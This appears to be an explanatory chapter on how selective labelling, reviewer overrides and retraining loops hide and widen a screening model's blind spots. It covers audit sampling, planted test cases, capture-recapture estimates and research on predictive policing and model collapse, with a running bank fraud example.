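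Suppose 5% of patients have hidden disease, whatever their ECG looks like. Among those with a normal ECG, doctors test 60% of the patients who have it and 5% of the rest. The odds rise from 1:19 to 12:19, so 39% of the tested patients with a normal ECG are ill. Doctors test nearly everybody with an abnormal ECG, so hidden disease stays at 5% in that group. Another 20% have disease that the ECG shows, for a total of 25%. A model trained on tested patients will therefore rate a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, which is correct for those patients. Among untested patients, however, only about 2% of those with a normal ECG are ill, against 25% of those with an abnormal one.

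The drop in AUC may partly reflect the different outcomes used, which were a stent or bypass in one group and a cardiac event in the other. A second experiment by Schubert and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained models on patients in Chongqing, China, each on a different diagnosis, and evaluated them all on the same untested American patients with the same outcome. The model trained on heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which tend to show on the ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The model trained on unstable angina, which may not show, had an AUC of 0.310. Cardiac events followed in 34.3% of the patients the angina model scored lowest and 5.7% of those it scored highest.

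The angina result may also have a simpler cause. Heart attack patients counted as negative examples for the angina model, so its training favored low scores for ECGs that look like heart attacks. This does not apply to the three other models, so their below-chance scores are harder to explain.

In the team's simulations, the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and some of the disease was invisible to the model. Reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not prevent the reversal, but reweighting them by their true probability of being tested did. That probability took into account information that the model never received. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when no relevant information is missing. In the running example, reweighting cannot correct for unflagged events because they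 have no chance of being reviewed.

### What an override log should record

A better log can preserve what an auditor will need later, though it still won't contain the missing labels. The Allegheny researchers could study overrides of faulty scores only because they could recover both the score that was shown and the score that should have been shown.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
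| The facts the model received, its version, its score and the cut-off | Reconstructing the recommendation after the customer's file has changed |
| How the event reached the reviewer: a flag, a random draw, a complaint or a planted test | Separating selected events from representative ones |
| The probability of selection, for random draws | Weighting events correctly in estimates and in any later training |
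| The reviewer, the time spent, and whether she saw the score first | Comparing reviewers and spotting flags accepted without a check |
| The reason for the decision and any fact the model lacked | Telling private information from error |
| The kind of harm she suspected or ruled out | Finding classes that reviewers never consider |
| The true outcome, its source and its date, with "unknown" kept apart from "harmless" | Preventing a lack of evidence from turning into a label |

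The reasons recorded for overrides deserve some scepticism, since reviewers may write down whatever closes the case fastest. Reviewers with 1,000 flags a month probably won't fill in the form honestly if it asks for more than a code from a short list and a line of free text.

*NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) describes override logging in the networks of very large data centres. The system recommends whether to take a faulty component out of service, and operators can approve the recommendation, override it, give a neutral response or skip it. The log records the time of each override, the operator's identity and an explanation. The system also keeps the chain of reasoning behind the recommendation and the result of a separate check against safety rules. These records cover much of the table above.

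However, the design's main measure, "alignment loss", is based only on operators' responses to recommendations. It is 1 for an override, 0.5 for a neutral response, between 0.2 and 0.4 for a skip, and 0 for an approval. The system shows operators only recommendations that score above a threshold, so a fault on which it recommends nothing gets no response and adds nothing to the loss. The loss could therefore fall while the system misses more faults.

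The paper's learning results come from simulations in which a program stood in for the operators. They include the falling alignment loss, a threshold that settled between 0.7 and 0.8, and the comparison with versions that lacked one component. The deployment results are self-reported, without the underlying data or a comparison group. They include 92% precision and 88% recall in predicting traffic imbalances, a 33% cut in repair time for some incidents, and 16 overrides in 12 months, under 1% of recommendations. The paper presents its work as a proof of concept rather than "a full production system", but also reports active use in production. An appendix partly resolves this by explaining that only some components, such as the override logging, are in use.

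Sixteen overrides in a year could mean that the recommendations were excellent or that operators rarely questioned them. Gaikwad and Doke assume that operators' feedback is trustworthy because the organisation investigates the causes of incidents. Those investigations would probably expose a bad override that led to an outage, but they are less likely to expose a bad recommendation that everybody accepted and that did its damage slowly.

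### Sampling the unflagged events

The most direct remedy is an audit sample, a set of events that auditors draw by chance and review carefully, whatever the model made of them. The trouble is that class B is rare. The 95,000 unflagged events include 80 from class B, so a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.84 of them on average. The probability that it contains none is

(1 − 80/95,000)^1,000 ≈ 43%

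An empty sample is therefore weak evidence. If auditors find no B event in a sample of 1,000, the system could still have missed up to about 285 of them at 95% confidence, a miss rate of 93%. The auditors need a sample of about 3,500 to have a 95% chance of finding even one, which costs $35,000 at the $10 per review assumed earlier. The 80 missed events cost $79,200 a month at $990 each, so the audit could pay for itself, but someone would have to suspect the losses already to order it.

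A small sample also makes the estimate unstable. Each B event found in a sample of 1,000 represents 95 in the full set. The model's estimated miss rate for class B is 0% if the auditors find none, 83% if they find one and 90% if they find two. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, having found no missed cases among the patients who had the definitive examination. A single missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%.

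Stratified sampling helps if the auditors have some idea where the missed events are. They divide the events into groups, or strata, and sample the suspicious groups more heavily. Suppose 9,500 of the unflagged payments went to newly opened accounts, and these include 60 of the 80 missed B events. The other 85,500 payments include the remaining 20.

| Sample of 1,000 | Chance of finding no B event | Standard error of the estimated number missed (true number 80) |
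|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all unflagged events | 43% | 87 |
| 800 from new accounts, 200 from the rest | 0.5% | 96 |
| 400 from new accounts, 600 from the rest | 7% | 65 |

Concentrating the audit on new accounts makes it almost certain that the auditors will find the problem, but doesn't help them measure its size. A single B event found among the 200 other payments would count as 428 in the estimate, so the estimated total is very uncertain. The second design suits auditors who want to know whether a blind spot exists, and the third suits those who already know it does and want to measure it.

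The auditors' hunch may also be wrong. If all 80 missed events were among the other payments, auditors using the 800/200 design would find none of them 83% of the time. Some of the sample should come from events nobody suspects, and the auditors must weight each event by the inverse of its probability of being drawn. Strata based on the model's own score are convenient but risky, because a model with a true blind spot gives class B the same low scores as harmless events.

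If auditors wrongly label just 0.5% of harmless events as class B, a sample of 1,000 will produce about six false discoveries for each real one, and the estimated number of missed events will be around 550. Every apparent B event therefore needs a second check, ideally against evidence from outside the record, such as a call to the customer. Auditors are just as likely to make the opposite error and miss a real B event, because the prevalence effect also applies to someone who sees two harmful events in a thousand.

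### Planting cases with known answers

Auditors can avoid the long wait for a rare event by planting cases with known answers in the normal work and seeing what happens to them. Cases added before the model runs test the whole process, while cases added directly to the review queue test only the reviewers.

Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that audits of government fraud detection should cover how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is. He names two habits to look for: relying too much on the risk score and favouring familiar patterns of fraud. Auditors can test for both with planted cases. To detect overreliance on the score, they attach a wrong recommendation to a clear case. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes pathologists whose accuracy rose when the model assisting them was right and fell when it was wrong. An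 audit that planted only correct recommendations would have missed the fall in accuracy.

The second habit calls for pairs of cases that differ in one respect. The same checklist describes a study that gave judges invented descriptions of defendants, some with an estimated risk of reoffending and some without. Adding the estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. These results show that the judges used the estimate differently for the two groups, and researchers could see this without knowing the right sentence for any defendant.

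Small sample size is a problem here too, though less so than in sampling. If reviewers dismiss 10 of 20 planted B events, the true dismissal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With 100 events, the range narrows to about 40–60%. But the monthly queue contains only 20 real B events, so planting another 20 doubles their prevalence, which may make reviewers more alert. Spreading 100 planted cases over ten months disturbs the queue less. Auditors also have to remove the planted cases before anyone freezes a real account or trains a model on the log.

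The deeper weakness is that auditors usually make planted cases by copying or adapting known B events, which are mostly the ones the system caught. Auditors may therefore learn little from a good score about the 80 that got through. They also cannot plant a type of fraud they have never heard of.

### Second review and capture-recapture

In an independent second review, another person judges the same event without seeing the first decision or the model's score. Dismissed flags are the obvious place to start because about 0.31% of them (10 of 3,185) are B events, nearly four times the rate among unflagged events. But a second reviewer who receives only dismissed flags knows what the first reviewer decided, so the auditors should mix in some confirmed flags.

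High agreement between the two is not reassuring by itself. If both dismiss every B event, they agree perfectly on all of them. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals, gets more out of the comparison. If the second reviewer finds half of the events that the first one found, and the two work independently, she has probably found half of all the events there are. This gives

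N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version by Chapman that is less biased in small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose two reviewers each read the whole queue and each finds 10 of the 20 flagged B events, with 5 in common. The simple formula gives 20, the right answer. Chapman's gives 19, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 26.

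Now suppose that 10 of the events are easy to spot and the other 10 look harmless to everyone. Both reviewers find the same 10, so m is 10 and both formulas give a total of 10. The confidence interval has zero width, even though the reviewers missed half of the events. Sources that tend to find the same cases always push the estimate down, and sources that tend to find different cases push it up. Real blind spots mostly push it down, because an event that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for others too.

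Having two people read the queue also reveals nothing about events outside it. Estimating those requires a second source such as victims' complaints. Suppose the reviewers confirmed 10 B events, victims reported 15, and the true total is 100. The estimated total would be 58 if two events appeared in both sources, 87 if one did, and 175 if none did. Complaints are unlikely to be independent either, since a blatant fraud is easier for both the bank and the victim to notice. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, reports a similar suspected dependence between hospital records and disease registers, because the doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the register.

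The review recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can examine how the sources depend on each other. But *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) stresses that every such estimate still rests on an untestable assumption about the cases that no source found. Models that fit the data equally well can give very different totals, and if no assumption is defensible, researchers should not publish an estimate.

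Random sampling is the dependable way out, as *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) argues. Epidemiologists call the random sample an anchor stream. Chance decides what enters it, so it is independent of the other source by design, however skewed that other source may be. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) lists the conditions. The organisers must notify people of their selection only after the first source has closed, link the records of both, lose almost nobody from the sample, and use an accurate test. For a bank, this means drawing the audit sample after the reviewers have finished the month's queue. The total is then

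N = cases the first source found + new cases in the sample / ψ

where ψ is the probability of selection into the sample. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) reports that this is often much more precise than an estimate from the random sample alone, because only the new cases need scaling up. If the bank samples one in 95 of all its events, flagged or not, and finds one B event that the reviewers had not confirmed, the estimate is 10 + 95 = 105. The anchor stream removes the doubt about independence but not the luck involved in finding one event or two.

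### Comparing reviewers whose cases differ

A manager may want to know which reviewers have the blind spot. Raw override rates can mislead her, because reviewers get different cases. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 flags, some on routine payments and some on complex ones:

| | Routine payments dismissed | Complex payments dismissed | All dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 600 of 800 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 66% |
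| Reviewer 2 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 245 of 700 (35%) | 48.5% |

Reviewer 2 dismisses a larger share of both routine and complex flags but a smaller share overall, because most of her cases are complex. The manager can compare the reviewers fairly by applying each one's dismissal rates to the same mix of cases. If 60% of the whole queue is routine, Reviewer 1's adjusted rate is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 30% = 57%, and Reviewer 2's is 62%.

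The groups in such a comparison must be known before the review. The manager can't use class B as a group, because an event gets that label only when a reviewer confirms it, so the log would show no dismissed B events however many reviewers had dismissed. She can instead group flags by payment type or by the model's reason for flagging them, or pay for a second review of the dismissals. Even if she knew every event's true class, the comparison would take a long time. At four B events a month, each reviewer sees 48 in a year, which is barely enough to distinguish one who dismisses 40% of them from one who dismisses 60%.

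Adjustment also corrects only for differences that somebody recorded. If the senior reviewer takes the hardest cases and nobody notes it, her record will look worse than it should. Assigning cases at random solves this, and economists have developed methods for situations that resemble random assignment. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) is a guide for practitioners. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows how to use the differences between decision-makers to calculate a model's error rate, or at least bounds on it, when some labels are missing. This works for bail because a lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict one would jail. The method can't recover labels for the 80 unflagged B events, because no reviewer receives them.

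Random assignment also makes it possible to compare reviewers without knowing how many harmful events each one missed, a point D'Amour draws from a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues. When flags are assigned at random, every reviewer receives about the same number of harmful events, so a reviewer who correctly confirms 20 more than her colleague must have missed about 20 fewer. An operator can use the same reasoning to compare two ways of working, such as showing reviewers the score or hiding it.

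Two random sets of 1,000 flags can easily differ by 20 harmful events by chance, so a month's data can't show whether a gap of that size reflects a real difference between reviewers. Over a year the gap would grow to about 240, compared with a chance variation of about 75. The manager must also count wrongly confirmed flags, or compare reviewers at equal confirmation rates as in the bail study, because a reviewer who confirms every flag will never dismiss a harmful event. The method measures only differences between reviewers, so it won't detect class B events that all of them dismiss.

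## How retraining can widen a gap: the mathematics

If the bank in the running example retrains its model on the override log, the new version learns from data in which most class B events are labeled harmless. Its flags then determine which events reviewers see, and therefore what the next log contains. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of such loops for police patrols that discover crime only where they go, models that label their own training data, and risk scores that people act on.

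### Patrols that discover crime only where they go

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, start with one police officer and two areas. The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in the first area and a black ball for every one in the second. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of the first area's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there.

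The model makes a favorable assumption about the police, that the officer discovers crime at the true local rate and has no bias in what she notices. It also assumes at first that nobody else reports crime.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, so that the right share of patrols is 50% each. The share of red balls settles down in the long run, but to a random value drawn from the distribution

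Beta(n₁, n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the long-run share of red averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. More patrols don't correct the initial imbalance, because the officer brings back crimes in proportion to her visits. If she tossed a coin each morning instead, the records would soon show that the areas were equal.

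The outcome is worse when the rates are unequal. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% of the time in the second, the second should get 52.4% of the patrols. In the urn model, it eventually gets all of them with probability 1. Black balls multiply slightly faster than red ones, which sends the officer to the second area more often, and nothing in the process stops this shift at 52.4%.

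However, this result describes what happens if the process runs forever, and with crime rates this close the drift is very slow. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would be 56% black after another 2,000 recorded crimes, and only 72% black after 3.5 million. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more or if the system stops using old records.

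#### How independent reports weaken the effect

Residents also report crimes, and their reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight of reports in the data, 1 − w the weight of the officer's discoveries, and λ₁ and λ₂ the two crime rates, with λ₂ the higher. If residents also report crime at the true rates, the first area's long-run share of patrols is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

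where s = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) is the correct share and κ = w(λ₁ + λ₂) / [(1 − w)(λ₂ − λ₁)] compares the weight of the reports with the difference in discovered crime. The formula gives these shares for the first area:

| Weight of reports | Crime rates of 10% and 11% | Crime rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| Correct share | 47.6% | 33.3% |

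Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete runaway. Equal weights nearly remove the error when the crime rates are close, but leave an error of 6.5 points when one area has twice as much crime as the other. Ensign and colleagues point out that predictions are most useful when areas differ. For a bank, victims' complaints are the equivalent of these reports, and they help only to the extent that victims notice class B as readily as class A.

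#### Correcting the data

Their correction filters the prediction system's input without changing the system itself. The police discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols that the area receives. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in the first area and 100 in the second, and discovers crime on 10% of days in both. She records 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The police keep 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, which leaves 9 crimes from each, so the filtered data correctly show equal rates. This discards 82 of the 100 records. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol rate would make the same correction without discarding any.

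Reports don't need this filter because they don't depend on where the officer went. When the data contain both reports and discoveries, the police filter only the discoveries and count reports from the unvisited area at full weight.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations of Oakland, California, with data from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In an urn that lost 1% of its balls a day, the first area's share rose toward 100% when the data contained only discoveries. The share settled at a wrong value when reports had equal weight, and close to 56.7% after the correction.

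The team then simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. Without the correction, its predictions fluctuated wildly from one run to the next. The correction made them vary around the right ratio, though they remained noisy. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) reports another simulation, in which patrols in Baltimore covered the city's neighbourhoods more evenly on the first day than about a year later.

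All these crimes were simulated. The correction may fail if officers or residents record crime less reliably in some places than in others, and it requires at least occasional patrols everywhere. In the running example, the 95,000 unflagged events are like an area that no officer ever visits.

### Models that label their own training data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models whose outputs end up in their successors' training data. For example, some people tag their photos by hand and others let a model do it, and developers later collect both from the internet. In each round, the training set gains m new examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the current model. The developers then retrain on everything collected so far.

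The measure of bias can be any average over the labels, such as the share of photos tagged "nurse". Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias differs, on average, from the bias of its training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

(m + k)/m × δ

With m = 1,000, k = 4,000 and δ = 2 percentage points, the limit is 5 × 2 = 10 points, however many rounds of retraining follow.

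To see why the bias stops growing there, suppose the training data already overstate the share of nurses by 8 percentage points. The model adds 2 points, so its own labels overstate the share by 10. The next batch contains 4,000 of these labels and 1,000 human labels that don't overstate the share, so the average excess is 8 points, the same as in the old data.

The proof assumes that the mix of photos doesn't change, that people keep labelling as they did at the start, and that δ doesn't increase as the training set grows. It also measures drift from the original human labels, which may themselves be wrong. If labellers miss 70% of class B events, a loop with no drift preserves that error.

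#### The likeliest label and the sampled label

How much a model amplifies the bias in its data depends on how it chooses labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of photos of female health workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and no clue in the photos to which job each woman has. A model that always picks the most likely label tags every new photo "nurse", so the share of nurses rises from 67% in the data to 100% in the model's labels. If the model instead samples its labels, choosing "nurse" at random two times out of three, it keeps the original mix.

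On individual photos, the sampling model is right in 5/9 of cases (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), while the model that always answers "nurse" is right in 6/9. Developers who judge a labelling model by its accuracy will therefore prefer the one that amplifies the bias. The same applies to class B events with a 0.5% chance of being harmful. "Harmless" is the most likely label for each of them, and if a model labels them all this way, the next model's training data will contain none of these events labelled harmful.

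Some models that always pick the most likely label still behave like samplers. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly, including the arbitrary differences between similar photos, tends to label new photos in about the same proportions as the training data. Taori and Hashimoto take this finding from earlier research, and researchers have not established that it holds for language models.

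#### Three experiments

The theory was tested on image classification, on text, and on a task that combines recognising an activity with labelling the people in a picture.

| What the team measured | Labels from the model | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos labelled "dog" (half the photos show dogs) | 80% | about 50% | 0.8 points higher after 90 rounds |
| The same | 50% | about 50% | 0.3 points higher after 90 rounds |
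| People labelled "female" in activities where 70% were | 80% | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| The same | 50% | 90% | 95% after 16 rounds |
| Quotation marks per text, sampled wording | 80% | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
| Quotation marks per text, likeliest wording | 80% | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

In the dog experiment, accuracy rose while the bias grew. As the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images, accuracy improved by 1.6 points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and by 2.4 points when it supplied half. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the growing bias. The bias was small here, but *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models repeatedly trained on their own text. The differences between demographic groups widened as the models got better at predicting text.

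In the activity experiment, the first model labelled 90% of the people female when the data had 70%, a δ of about 20 points. With humans supplying half the labels, the bound allows 40 points of drift, or 110% women, so it rules out nothing. The loop also pushed activities with a male majority further towards men, to under 10% women. Averaged over all activities, these two shifts would partly cancel out, so the overall share of women could look stable.

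The text experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to complete sentences, with quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text. When the model generated the most likely wording, the increase in quotation marks exceeded the theoretical limit, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to the lack of any guarantee that δ stays small. The share of toxic completions fell from about 14.5% to 11.5% in this setting, but didn't change with sampling. The first model was already less toxic than its training data, 23% of which was toxic, and the loop increased that difference.

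The researchers also trained GPT-2 for five times as long so that it would memorise its data and behave more like a sampler. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text (its perplexity rose from 32 to 599, where lower is better), and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data. The experiment supports the theory, but few developers would accept these drawbacks.

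### Scores that change the outcomes they predict

In the patrol and labelling loops, the model affects what gets recorded. A model's score can also change the outcome itself. A doctor who sees a patient's high risk score may prevent the harm, and the next model then learns that similar patients do well.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of influenza. High estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, and few people then fall ill. A model trained on that season's data rates the risk as low, which could suggest that vaccination is no longer needed. The same can happen with a score that warns against a dangerous drug. Doctors take patients off the drug, fewer patients need emergency care, and the updated model underestimates the drug's danger.

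This happens because the developers train the new model on facts recorded before anyone acted and outcomes recorded afterwards. Liley and colleagues write the process as

ρₙₑₓₜ = h(ρ)

where ρ is the current score for a given kind of patient and h(ρ) is the risk that remains after people respond to it. They assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention, so h slopes downwards. They also assume that each round involves new patients, that doctors respond to scores in the same way every time, and that the developers use only the latest round's data.

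Suppose a patient has a 40% risk without treatment, and doctors reduce it by a percentage equal to the model's score. A score of 40% cuts the risk to 0.40 × (1 − 0.40) = 24%, so the next model gives a score of 24%. Doctors then do less, so the risk rises to 30.4%, which becomes the next score. The scores after that are 27.8% and 28.9%, and they settle at 28.6%. This final score correctly predicts the risk that remains once doctors have responded to it, but anyone who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate the danger.

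A sharper response prevents the scores from settling. If doctors treat everyone with a score above 20%, and treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, patients whom the first model scores at 40% get treated, and the second model scores them at 10%. Nobody then treats these patients, 40% of them come to harm, and the third model scores them at 40% again. For smooth responses, Liley and colleagues prove that the scores keep alternating between two values if h has a slope of −1 or steeper at the point where they would otherwise settle. Even when the scores settle, the result does not generally prevent the most harm possible for a given budget.

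Their simulation shows how updating can also mislead the people who choose between models. A crude first model had an average error of 0.124, on a scale where 0 is perfect. A better one would have had an error of 0.056 if nobody had acted on the scores. Because doctors did act on the first model's scores, the better model's error was 0.197, and a hospital could easily have rejected it. The paper contains no trial in a real hospital, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

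If a bank labels payments by whether the customer lost money, the 1,805 class A frauds that the model caught and the bank blocked will all look harmless. The next model may then miss class A too. Labelling payments by the reviewer's finding avoids this but brings in the reviewer's mistakes.

Acting on a wrong score can also make it look correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The hospital gives the patient lower priority for a life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and retraining on that outcome reinforces the mistake. Retraining therefore tends to lower risk scores when people act to prevent the predicted outcome, and to reinforce them when people give up on the case.

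The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a random group for whom nobody calculates a score, so that their outcomes reflect the original risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) describes the trade-off in choosing the group's size. If the group is small, the new score is inaccurate for everyone, but each person added to it goes without the benefit of a score. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the hold-out set, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

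### The running example over three rounds

The following rule is invented for illustration. If every class B event in the training data is labeled correctly, the model flags 20% of new B events, as in the original example. If only some are, it flags proportionally fewer. There are 100 B events each month, and reviewers wrongly dismiss half of those they see. Every event the model doesn't flag enters the log as harmless. The first version trains on a month of correct labels, and each later version trains only on the latest log.

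| | B events labelled harmful in the training data | B events flagged | B events confirmed | Model's miss rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 100 of 100 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| Round 2 | 10 of 100 | 2 | 1 | 98% |
| Round 3 | 1 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8% |

By round 3, the model flags one B event every five months, and reviewers confirm one every ten months. The first retraining causes almost all of this decline.

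The overall miss rate again reflects little of this. It rises only from 8.75% to 9.65% in round 2, and if the new version also missed 4% of class A instead of 5%, the overall rate would fall slightly, much as accuracy rose in the dog experiment.

Other ways of building the training set give different results under the same rule:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
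| Latest log only | 80% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| The first month plus all logs since | 80% | 89% | 92.3% | slowly approaches 100% |
| Latest log, with correct labels for a random fifth of events | 80% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Correct labels for every event | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Keeping the old data slows the decline, but each new log dilutes the original correct labels. Auditing a random fifth limits how far the decline goes, and costs $200,000 a month for 20,000 reviews at $10 each. The bank gets a poor return on this money because the other four-fifths still contain false "harmless" labels. If it trained on the audited fifth alone, all its B examples would be labeled correctly and the miss rate would stay at 80%. The result would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because there would be only 20 such examples and the rule doesn't account for that. Even so, leaving out the unchecked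 labels would help the bank more than adding correct ones alongside them.

Taori and Hashimoto's bound doesn't help here because it is informative only for small biases, and a blind spot is by definition a large one. The model flags only 20% of B events even when all its labels are correct, so δ is 80 points. With one careful label in five, the limit is 400 points, although a bias can't exceed 100.

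### When a gap grows, levels off or shrinks

A single formula approximates all these loops:

next gap = a × current gap + b

Here a is the part of the current gap that carries over through the training data, and b is what each round adds regardless of the current gap. If a is between −1 and 1, the gap levels off at b/(1 − a), shrinking if it starts above that level. If a is 1, the gap stays the same when b is zero and keeps growing when b is positive. If a is −1 or below, the values swing back and forth.

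| Loop | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, equal crime rates | 1 | 0 on average | The initial imbalance persists |
| Urn, rates of 10% and 11% | about 1 | above 0 | One area eventually gets all the patrols |
| 80% model labels, δ = 2 points | 0.8 | 2 points | Bias levels off at 10 points |
| Doctors reduce a 40% risk in proportion to the score | −0.4 | 40 points | The score settles at 28.6% |
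| Class B, latest log only | 0.1 | 90 points | The miss rate approaches 100% |

In the last two rows, the "gap" is the score and the miss rate. In the labelling row, each new batch replaces the last. This assumption changes how quickly the final level is reached, but not the level itself.

The class B row shows that a loop can do severe harm even when very little carries over from one round to the next. Most of the harm comes from b, because each month's log has the wrong label for nearly all the B events, whether or not the previous log did. Keeping old data does little to fix this, so the bank has to change how events get their labels.

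Errors that level off can still be too large to tolerate. In one recommender simulation in Baumann's thesis, each recommendation made people 20% more likely to click, and each decision not to recommend made them 20% less likely. The model started out unbiased, but its estimates of people's real interests drifted for about 10,000 steps, until the errors stabilised at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

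Fresh human labels lower a, but researchers disagree about how many a system needs. The debate mostly concerns generative models that train on their own output, which can lose the rare parts of the original data, a failure known as model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises earlier results in which rare cases disappear if each round's output replaces the old data, but the process stays stable if the output is added to the old data. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" should mean, some researchers hold that any lasting share of synthetic data causes serious damage, while others find that errors probably stay bounded when data accumulate, even as the human share falls towards zero.

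Whether retraining leads to collapse depends largely on whether new real data keep arriving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected real data, above which collapse does not occur. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, calculate a minimum rate of human data and argue that an earlier bound can be meaningless for models with very many possible outputs. Neither paper establishes a single safe percentage for a system that screens events.

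Even if the average error stays bounded, a rare class may also disappear. If sampling from one model to train the next yields an average of three examples of a class, there is a 5% chance that it yields none. Once the class is gone, it can't return without outside data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore tries to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare type of output falls below a set fraction within a limited number of rounds.

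Human labels reduce a gap only if they are more accurate than the model's. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) extend Taori and Hashimoto's set-up with biased human labels and applicants who improve their qualifications to suit the latest model. As retraining continues, the model accepts a growing share of applicants. Under certain conditions on how qualifications are distributed, the difference between the share accepted and the share qualified grows if the human labels are fair or too generous. If the labels are too harsh, the difference shrinks, or first shrinks and then grows. It shrinks because the harsh labels and the model's rising acceptance rate are errors in opposite directions, so a developer who sees it fall can't assume it will keep falling. In their simulations, with 20 model labels for every human one, the model tended towards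 accepting everybody. Sampling the labels stabilised the process but preserved the unfairness between groups that the human labels had introduced.

The quickest way to shrink the gap for class B is to break the feedback loop. If the bank discarded its logs after round 3 and trained on one full month of correct labels, the miss rate would fall from 99.8% to 80% in a single step. Getting below 80% is a separate problem, because the first model already missed that share of class B events before any feedback began.

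## What has been measured about feedback loops in practice

Researchers have looked for feedback loops in simulations using real records, in experiments with volunteers, and in a few systems in daily use. A simulation can cover hundreds of rounds, but the researcher has to assume how people respond to the model. Field studies record real responses, but so far they have been short or have measured things that would not reveal a blind spot.

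### Simulated patrols on real crime records

In the best-known simulation, described in *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran Oakland police records of drug crime through PredPol's published algorithm. To estimate where drug crime happens, they combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

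The algorithm then chose places to patrol for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The simulated patrols did not change the records, so this disparity came from a skew already in the records rather than from feedback.

Lum and Isaac tested for feedback in a second run. They increased the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted places, relative to the rest of the city, rose further and further above its level in the first run.

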